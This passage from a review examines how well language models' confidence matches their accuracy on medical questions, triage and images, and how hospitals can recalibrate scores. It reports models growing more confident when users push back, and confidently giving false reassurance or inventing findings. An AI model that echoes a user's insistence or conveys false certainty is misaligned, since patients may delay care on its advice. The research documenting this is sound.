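| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini's calibration error was one and a half times as large as Claude's. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is too small to matter. Boie and colleagues note that some of the variation may come from differences in how models use the 0 to 100 scale to express confidence.

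The ECE for individual specialties ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, but small samples inflate these figures. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would still have an ECE of about 0.024 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several confidence levels. The models may therefore have been close to perfectly calibrated on skin questions. Chance cannot easily explain the 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the calibration curves also show systematic overconfidence.

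Boie and colleagues suggest that skin disease may be better represented in training data, and that questions on preventive medicine may have less clear-cut answers. But they did not control for difficulty, and accuracy was also highest for skin and lowest for preventive medicine. If a model's stated confidence is roughly the same in every subject, it will be most overconfident where the questions are hardest. A hospital could therefore start by looking for the specialties where its model makes the most mistakes.

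### Warnings and missing options

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models' confidence falls when it should. In their first experiment, they repeated their 500 questions with three increasingly strong warnings, ranging from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be "insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis".

The warnings had little effect on average confidence. GPT-4o's fell from 0.909 with no warning to 0.895 with the strongest. The paper treats this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warnings did not change the questions. According to the abstract, accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, yet in the results no model's accuracy moved by more than 2.4 percentage points from its starting level. If accuracy stays the same, a calibrated model's confidence should too. The experiment does show that a warning in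 the prompt does not reliably correct existing overconfidence. The strongest warning cut GPT-4o-mini's unsafe confident errors from 24.8% to 16.2% of answers, but barely changed the rates for LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

GPT-5 remained slightly underconfident at every level of warning, and its unsafe confident errors stayed at about 3%.

The second experiment was harder. The researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other choice was wrong.

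| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |

No model abstained even 40% of the time. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it had fewer than half as many unsafe confident errors, because its confidence dropped when the right option disappeared. Only about 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 0.8 or more, against about 69% for GPT-4o. A system that withheld answers below 0.8 would therefore have caught most of GPT-5's mistakes. (LLaMA-3's figures do not quite add up. The paper counts 79.8% of its answers as wrong choices but 82.8% as unsafe errors, perhaps because it treats unreadable responses differently in the two counts.)

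The test has a flaw that probably makes the models look worse at abstaining than they are. The researchers changed the answer options but left the question text alone. If a question describes a textbook case of measles and measles is missing from the options, the question still gives enough information for a diagnosis, and the correct answer is "none of these". A model might reject "insufficient information" because it is false. That would not justify high confidence in one of the remaining options, so the last column is better evidence than the first.

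### Missing and conflicting evidence

A stricter test changes the clinical evidence itself. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* did this with 45 invented cases in which GPT-4.1 nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, incomplete or conflicting. Each case appeared with three versions of the prompt.

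The model's average confidence was 78.4%, while its accuracy was 93.5%. Its confidence rose as the evidence became stronger and fell by about 5 points when information was missing. But conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing how the prompt presented the two diagnoses had a larger effect, about 3 points.

This may explain why the model was overconfident about moderate Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting signs of depression. It tended to choose depression when the evidence was unclear, and its confidence did not fall enough to reflect the conflict. But the nine trials in that condition came from only three cases, each run with three prompts, so one unusual case could account for up to three of the five wrong answers.

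GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same test, but its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by more than 21 points. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but a cautious threshold would send many correct answers to a clinician for unnecessary review.

### As a consultation goes on

In a real consultation, evidence arrives gradually, so a model's confidence should start low and rise as the patient says more. Ren and colleagues tested this by asking for a diagnosis after 1% of the patient's information (a single exchange or sentence), and then after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the amount of information.

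For GPT-4.1, average stated confidence rose with accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three sets of cases. Agreement between repeated answers was a much less reliable indicator of accuracy, with a correlation of only about 0.1 in the simulated dialogues.

A high correlation between confidence and accuracy does not mean good calibration. If confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, the correlation could be perfect, but the model would still be badly overconfident throughout. As with specialties, an average over the stages can also hide overconfidence at the start, when a premature diagnosis can cut the questioning short.

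Ren and colleagues argue that a medical confidence score should reflect both whether the diagnosis is right and whether the patient has given enough information. A score calibrated separately at each stage would already largely do so, because it would be low whenever the model had too little information to be accurate.

A model's confidence can also become less reliable when a patient disputes its answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) followed models' first answers with messages that used various persuasive strategies. In the second turn, calibration became much worse and the models became more overconfident. Many of the answers that gained confidence had changed from right to wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links this kind of behaviour to training on human feedback, which can lead a model to adjust its confidence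 to agree with the user. If a parent insists that a child's fever is just a cold, the model may become more confident because of that insistence alone.

### Medical images

Overconfidence is generally worse when the question involves an image. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested eight open models on questions about scans and X-rays, using the agreement between 20 repeated answers as the confidence score. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Calibration was worse on open-ended questions than on closed ones, which have fixed answers. For the mid-sized models, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.419 on open-ended questions and 0.243 on closed ones.

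*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) found high-confidence errors in six models that answered questions about brain MRI scans. These errors made up 33% to 46% of all answers, and average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. Comparing a medical model with a general one from the same family suggested that medical training had improved tumour detection but not the reliability of the confidence scores.

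Confidence may mislead partly because it does not depend much on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced X-rays with others for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems repeated their original answer, now wrong, on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. Another answered "yes" whatever the image showed. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that received the X-rays. Confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image, so high confidence did not show that the model had used the evidence a radiologist would look for.

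*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether chatbots could use heart tracings to recognise a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Gemini and ChatGPT were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not help a doctor decide which readings to distrust. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, while ChatGPT's was 75.1% and 72.7%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every tracing. ChatGPT's was 0.230.

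Newer models can read images better. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that Gemini 3 Pro made real use of the exam's images, while the Claude models gained modestly from them and GPT-5.1 showed no significant gain. These results concern accuracy, and better image reading does not guarantee better calibration.

### From exam questions to patients

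Most of these results come from exam questions, which are easy to mark and have an agreed right answer. Such questions are good for comparing models under the same conditions, and a model that is overconfident when the right answer is listed is unlikely to do better without the list. They are much less useful for estimating how large the error will be in a clinic, because an examiner has already chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. Mariya warns that calibration on exam-style questions is not evidence of clinical safety.

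*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested the effect of format by turning exam cases into simulated consultations, in which the model had to question the patient. Accuracy fell sharply across 15 models, although the cases were identical. Within a consultation, accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, even when the models kept asking relevant questions. Resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate in matched simulations and needed fewer turns. The models often stopped too early or missed the findings that would have settled the diagnosis. Overconfidence was not their only problem, because they also often hedged when they should have committed to an answer.

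Accuracy can also be much lower with real patients than on exam questions. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* gave three chatbots structured clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 outpatients. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 48.3%, compared with 90.8% for the physicians' primary diagnosis. These figures measure only agreement, but they show how easily a model that is well calibrated on an exam could be overconfident in a clinic. GPT-5's average confidence of 0.81 was slightly too low for the 500 exam questions, but the same confidence would be 16 points too high for a model that was right 65% of the time.

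## How overconfident answers reach and harm patients

A wrong answer from a medical AI system does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose a woman with sudden breathlessness asks a chatbot whether she needs to go to hospital. It tells her confidently that she is having a panic attack and can wait for a doctor's appointment, so she stays at home. If she has a clot in her lungs, she gets treatment late or not at all. A confident wrong diagnosis can also lead a patient to take a drug that doesn't help, or a doctor to order an unnecessary scan.

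Calibration can interrupt this sequence at some steps but not at others.

| Step | What can go wrong | Could calibrated confidence help? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient describes the problem | They leave out a decisive symptom | Only partly, because the model cannot see what is missing |
| The model answers | The answer is wrong | It does not correct the answer, but a low score can mark it as doubtful |
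| The reader judges the answer | A fluent wrong answer looks reliable | Yes, if the reader sees the score and understands it |
| The reader acts | They stay at home or take the wrong drug | Only if they have an alternative, such as a doctor to call |
| The illness or treatment takes its course | The patient gets worse | No |

A developer can also use the score without showing it to anyone, by withholding doubtful answers and passing those cases to a clinician.

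### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage advice two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

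The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were borderline cases with two acceptable levels.

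The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). These are the results for the 480 responses to vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
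| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The system did worst at the two extremes. In all 33 under-triaged emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot sent patients with ketoacidosis to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't. The researchers later tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate was 33 out of 192, or 17%. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed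 the answers, so the test contains far fewer independent cases than 960.

The asthma errors show that a model can give false reassurance even when it identifies a warning sign. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and could blow out air at only about 60% of their usual best rate. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide was also slightly raised, a sign that breathing may be about to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned the raised carbon dioxide in an explanation but still advised waiting because the patient could speak in full sentences.

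In the ketoacidosis case, the system under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses when it had laboratory results and in none when it didn't. The results confirmed the emergency but also included some normal values, which the system called reassuring in several explanations. For patients who could safely stay at home, however, test results cut over-triage from 95.3% to 34.4%. Most people asking a chatbot from home have no such results, so they are likely to get the more cautious advice. That can lead to unnecessary appointments and tests, which anyone setting a threshold for urgent care has to take into account.

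A remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor had a clear effect only in borderline cases. In those cases, it raised the share of responses that departed from the system's baseline advice from 3.3% to 13.3% (an odds ratio of 11.7). The danger is smaller than this increase suggests, because only 21 of the 40 changed responses, with and without the remark, recommended less urgent care than the baseline. Of the 480 borderline responses, 3 fell below the lowest level of urgency the doctors considered safe.

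The researchers also tested a banner that should show a US crisis line number when a user describes suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes, with no consistent relation to the seriousness of the risk. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results.

### Confidence scores in the triage test

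The main results of this test concern decisions, so they bear on calibration only indirectly. A wrong triage letter doesn't show how confident the model was in its advice. The researchers also collected confidence scores, and analysed them after a reviewer asked whether the scores were related to the errors.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average confidence of 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for wrong ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that implies an AUROC of about 0.61. Even this small difference seems to arise because confidence was slightly higher on easier vignettes. Among the 16 responses to the same vignette, confidence had no detectable relation to whether the advice was right.

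ChatGPT Health was close to calibrated on average. About 81% of its 960 responses were right, counting either acceptable level as correct in borderline cases, and its average confidence was about 79%. But its confidence scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the two evolving emergencies it was right only 48% of the time, so confidence near its average would have been far too high.

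A confidence threshold would not have protected many of these patients. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold of 76% would have flagged half of the 180 wrong responses, but also about 275 of the 780 right ones. Recalibration alone would not separate wrong responses from right ones any better, because it usually leaves the scores in the same order.

### OpenAI's objection and a replication

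An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers required a single recommendation from a single message. In their prompt, the researchers told the system to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

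Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that their tidy, complete case descriptions probably made the task easier than real use. Both points are reasonable. Real use may be harder because a patient may leave out something important, or easier because a good follow-up question may bring it out.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters by running the original 60 vignettes through six leading models and changing the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The last column covers the four emergency vignettes behind the original 52%.

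| Message | Answer | Overall accuracy | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

An early version of the paper attributed the failures to forcing models to choose a letter. It based this on a smaller study with different cases, in which models scored 6.4 points higher on natural messages than on exam-style prompts. In the replication with the original vignettes, however, under-triage was lowest when the models had to choose a letter. The latest version, from October 2026, therefore claims only that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format.

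The 50% figure for free text also needs careful interpretation, because every answer counted as under-triage advised prompt care but did not send the patient straight to the emergency department. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The language models that graded the answers had to match such advice to a single lettered option, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Of all the free-text answers, 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to find out.

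Such advice can be sensible, but it leaves part of the triage to the patient. Someone who has no meter, misunderstands the instruction or stops reading at "be seen today" may not reach hospital in time, and a single-message test can't show whether that will happen.

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it cannot show that the original result was wrong for that product. Its 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, because the replication used only the basic version of each vignette, while the original study also tested variations. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four basic versions. The most persistent failure in both studies was the asthma case described by symptoms alone. With the original prompt, the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs.

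Even in this case, the one doctor who audited a sample of the replication's answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If doctors disagree about the right answer, they will also disagree about whether 80% confidence was justified. Anyone measuring the calibration of triage advice therefore first has to settle the correct level of urgency and decide how to score advice that depends on what the patient does next.

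### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to get help from one of three language models or from whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

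The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 95% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 35% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

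The second drop occurred between the conversation and the decision. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A useful confidence score for each suggestion might help them choose.

Calibration helps much less when a patient leaves out an important symptom. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same message about a headache. For 950 of them, the right advice is to rest at home. The other 50 need urgent care and have a stiff neck that they don't mention. A calibrated model would assign the advice to rest a confidence of 0.95 in every case. No confidence threshold could pick out the 50, because all the messages are the same. The model could treat a 5% risk of serious illness as too high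 and send all 1,000 for urgent care, or it could ask each person whether they have a stiff neck.

A confidence score can reflect that an important question is unanswered, as MedConf's does when decisive symptoms are missing. Calibrating on messages from real patients rather than complete case summaries would also lower scores to reflect how often people leave things out. However, neither method can identify which patients have a symptom they didn't mention, such as a stiff neck.

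In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, patient safety specialist Ranji draws on this trial and the ChatGPT Health test to advise patients against using public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. The trial only partly supports that advice. People using the models were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions but about as good at choosing a level of care, with around 43% correct overall. The models also date from 2024, so current ones may ask better questions.

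### How readers judge confidence

Most chatbots do not show a confidence score, so readers judge an answer by its wording. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell whether a language model's answer is right. They showed 301 people models' answers to general-knowledge and academic questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' token probabilities separated them better on the same questions (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78), so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not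 convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore seem more reliable to a patient when it comes with several paragraphs of reasoning than when it is given in one sentence.

People's trust was closer to the model's real accuracy when the wording of its explanations matched its confidence. The researchers had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and then selected the responses in which this wording matched the token probability. These responses did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because people seldom knew enough to correct the model. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time.

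This limitation may matter less in medicine, because a patient who learns that an answer is doubtful can call a doctor instead of working out the right one. The experiment did not offer that option, so it may understate the value of an honest warning. It also used older models and included no medical questions. Clinicians know more than the public, but they too can accept wrong output from a machine, a tendency called automation bias.

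A confidence score can also make matters worse if it is high for almost every answer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real radiology reports and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Another language model graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them. Of the 146 clinically significant errors reported, 129 (88%) had a confidence of 8 or more. In one example, a model gave false reassurance about a new blood clot. In another, a model that had been given the patient's age, 87, invented a rib fracture and recommended care for it.

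The 88% figure mostly reflects how often the models gave high scores. All three gave more than 95% of their answers a score of at least 8, so most errors were bound to have high scores too. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of high-confidence answers were inadequate, the same share as for all its answers, so a high score did not help identify adequate answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rare low scores were more useful. The published rates imply that it scored about 140 of its 4,000 answers below 8, and those answers contained 10 of its 26 serious errors. The rate of serious error was therefore roughly 7% for answers scored below 8 and 0.4% for the rest. These rates are uncertain because there were only 26 serious errors, but they suggest that a low score can justify action even when a high score gives little reassurance. No patients took part in this study, so it does not show how people would respond to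 high or low scores.

### Evidence of actual injury

There is little evidence that confident errors from chatbots have injured patients. Every study in this section used written scenarios or simulated questions, so none could record an injury.

Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits from people who say that relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT. These allegations do not show that miscalibrated confidence caused an injury. Long conversations about mental health also raise problems other than calibration, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user when it should not.

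If even one in 100,000 of those 40 million users came to serious harm, that would be 400 people. The 40 million figure probably describes ChatGPT as a whole. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives it as the number of people using ChatGPT Health each day, but Axios published the figure two days before that product launched, and OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access.

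Injuries of this kind would also be hard to recognise. A patient who stays at home because of a chatbot's advice and later arrives at hospital very ill looks like any other patient who came in late. To link the delay to the advice, a doctor would have to ask about the chatbot, see the conversation and judge what the patient would have done without it. That judgement is difficult because people often underestimate how ill they are. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants tended to choose care that was not urgent enough whether or not they had used a language model.

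## Correcting confidence scores with local data

If answers scored 0.95 turn out to be right only 90% of the time, a hospital can replace 0.95 with 0.90. This is called recalibration: adjusting confidence scores, using cases with known outcomes, so that they match observed accuracy. It has three steps:

1. Collect the system's answers to cases from the place where clinicians will use it, and have experts mark them.
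2. Use some of these cases to fit a rule that turns each original score into a corrected one.
3. Test the rule on the cases held back.

The cases used to correct confidence scores should be local because the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different settings. A correction fitted to exam questions produces scores that match accuracy on exams, which may be much higher than accuracy in a clinic.

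### What changes in the 1,000 answers

In the earlier example, answers scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 were right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The simplest correction is to replace each score with the observed accuracy.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.085 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unsafe confident errors (τ = 0.8) | 15% | 6% |

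The system still makes 200 mistakes, but fewer are unsafe confident errors because the 300 answers that previously scored 0.85 now score 0.70, which is below τ. Of the 600 answers with the highest score, 60 are still wrong, and the score does not distinguish them from the correct ones. The score no longer overstates the accuracy of these 600 answers, so a hospital that releases only answers scored 0.95 or higher would now release none.

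The ECE of zero doesn't show that the correction works, because the correction was calculated from the same answers. It needs to be tested on separate cases. On 1,000 new answers of exactly the same kind, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.02.

### Three ways to fit the correction

Most scores take many values, and each value has too few cases to measure accuracy directly, so developers fit a curve. Two common methods adjust the log-odds of the score, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and convert the result back to a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

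Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

corrected score = σ(logit(c) / T)

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from it. When the developer has the model's raw scores for all the answer options, the usual version divides those by T instead, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes. (This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.)

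Platt scaling has two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected score = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The slope changes how spread out the scores are, and the intercept moves them all up or down. For both methods, the developer chooses the values that minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the same penalty used in pretraining.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the corrected values m(c) that minimise

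Σ (outcome − m(c))²

on the condition that m(c) never falls as c rises. If 100 answers scored 0.90 were right 85% of the time and 100 scored 0.95 were right 80% of the time, the order is wrong, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.825.

Fitted to the 1,000 answers, the methods give these results:

| Original score | Temperature (T = 1.48) | Platt (a = 0.90, b = −0.56) | Isotonic | Observed accuracy |
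|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 50% |
| ECE | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0 | |

Temperature scaling does worst here because it cannot bring a score above 0.5 down to 0.5 or lower, however large the temperature T is. This matters for models that are usually wrong but state high confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested 11 small models on two non-medical tasks. In one case, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

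Platt scaling fails when the errors don't fit the shape of its curve, for instance if a model is overconfident only for scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Isotonic regression can fit such a pattern, but it can also fit random noise, and it merges scores that a hospital may want to keep apart. In the same study of small models, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, which leaves few places to set a threshold.

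Methods that estimate more values need more cases. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so a hundred or so marked cases may be enough if they include a fair number of errors. Isotonic regression fits a step function and estimates a value for every step. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that isotonic regression helped less than Platt scaling on small samples of medical questions. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, but ECE fell below 0.05 in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style. Testing a correction takes more data than fitting a simple one, because a calibration curve needs at least 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones.

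### Tests on medical images

Recalibration usually lowers calibration error a great deal. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* applied it to the stated confidence of mid-sized open models answering questions about scans and X-rays. The study fitted each correction on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Questions | ECE before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
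|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

These figures probably overstate slightly how well the corrections work. When the researchers sorted answers into groups of equal size instead, the remaining error was about 0.10, although small groups also add noise.

Prompting improved calibration much less in a separate study. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, warned models that they would be punished for confident errors, challenged their answers, and had a second language model revise the confidence. For one medical model, this lowered the average ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. The method needs no marked local cases, but it takes several model calls per question, while a fitted correction needs almost no computation to apply.

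### Why recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores. If a wrong answer scored higher than a right one before the correction, it still does afterwards, so the AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling also preserves the order, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties.

In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They asked MedGemma, an open medical model, to identify the type of tissue in about 10,000 microscope images from bowel samples. It was right 40.6% of the time and gave 96% of the images the same confidence score. The AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.499, so they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

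Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.553 to an almost perfect 0.010. However, the Brier score was 0.240, the same as giving every image the model's overall accuracy as its score, because the corrected scores were little more than that average. The fitted slope was slightly negative (−0.017), so the correction also reversed the order of the scores, though this hardly mattered because they contained so little information. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.106 simply by moving every score close to 0.5, which happened to be about 0.10 away from the accuracy.

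Gemma 3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, was less accurate on these images, but its confidence scores were more useful, with an AUROC of 0.698. After isotonic regression, its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.230 for a constant score.

A correction needs new information to improve the ranking. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* added a second signal to Platt scaling, a measure of how much a model's answers depended on the image. The measure was based on ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy. This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions, but the gains were inconsistent on closed questions. Between 100 and 200 marked cases were enough for stable results, though the model had to produce 20 extra answers for each new question.

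In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues replaced the confidence score. For each diagnosis on a fixed list, a language model writes invented case descriptions, and a program assigns higher probabilities to diagnoses whose descriptions resemble the real case. A clinician can also supply starting probabilities, such as how common each disease is locally. On published case reports, this method had an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.760 for token probability. It was also right far more often (96% against about 50%), so it is better understood as a different diagnostic method than as a correction.

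### Subgroups and new hospitals

A single correction can be right on average but wrong for particular patients. In the 1,000-answer example, answers scored 0.95 were right 98% of the time on skin disease but only 74% on preventive medicine. Replacing 0.95 with 0.90 makes the score 8 points too low for skin disease and leaves it 16 points too high for preventive medicine. Correcting each specialty separately would give scores of 0.98 and 0.74, and would raise the overall AUROC from 0.71 to 0.77 because the specialty adds new information. However, each specialty would need enough marked cases of its own.

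Applying one correction to all patients can even worsen dangerous overconfidence in a subgroup. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* was underconfident overall, so a correction fitted to all its dementia cases would tend to raise its scores, even in the one group where it was already overconfident.

Corrections have had mixed results when moved to a new place. Sinhal and colleagues applied the corrections from their first set of images, unchanged, to images from different patients. Gemma 3's correction still helped, with a Brier score of 0.186 against 0.216 for a constant confidence score. For a conventional image classifier, temperature scaling barely reduced the ECE, from 0.058 to 0.054. The researchers had fitted that temperature on images from the same slides as the training data. The classifier was right on 99.7% of those images but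 91.1% of the new patients' images, so the fitting images had been too easy to reveal the calibration error.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that its two-signal correction transferred fairly well between three public sets of radiology questions. These sets may resemble one another more than the cases at two different hospitals do, so a hospital should test a correction fitted elsewhere on its own cases before relying on it.

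### Conformal prediction

Recalibration attaches a better number to one answer. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of candidate diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For an error allowance α, the guarantee is

P(the right diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a hospital has 99 marked cases and allows a 10% error rate. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly. It then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is

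(number of cases + 1) × (1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Say that score is 0.80. For a new patient, the set then includes every diagnosis whose own score is 0.80 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives pneumonia 0.55, a clot in the lungs 0.25, heart failure 0.12 and everything else less, the set is pneumonia and a clot.

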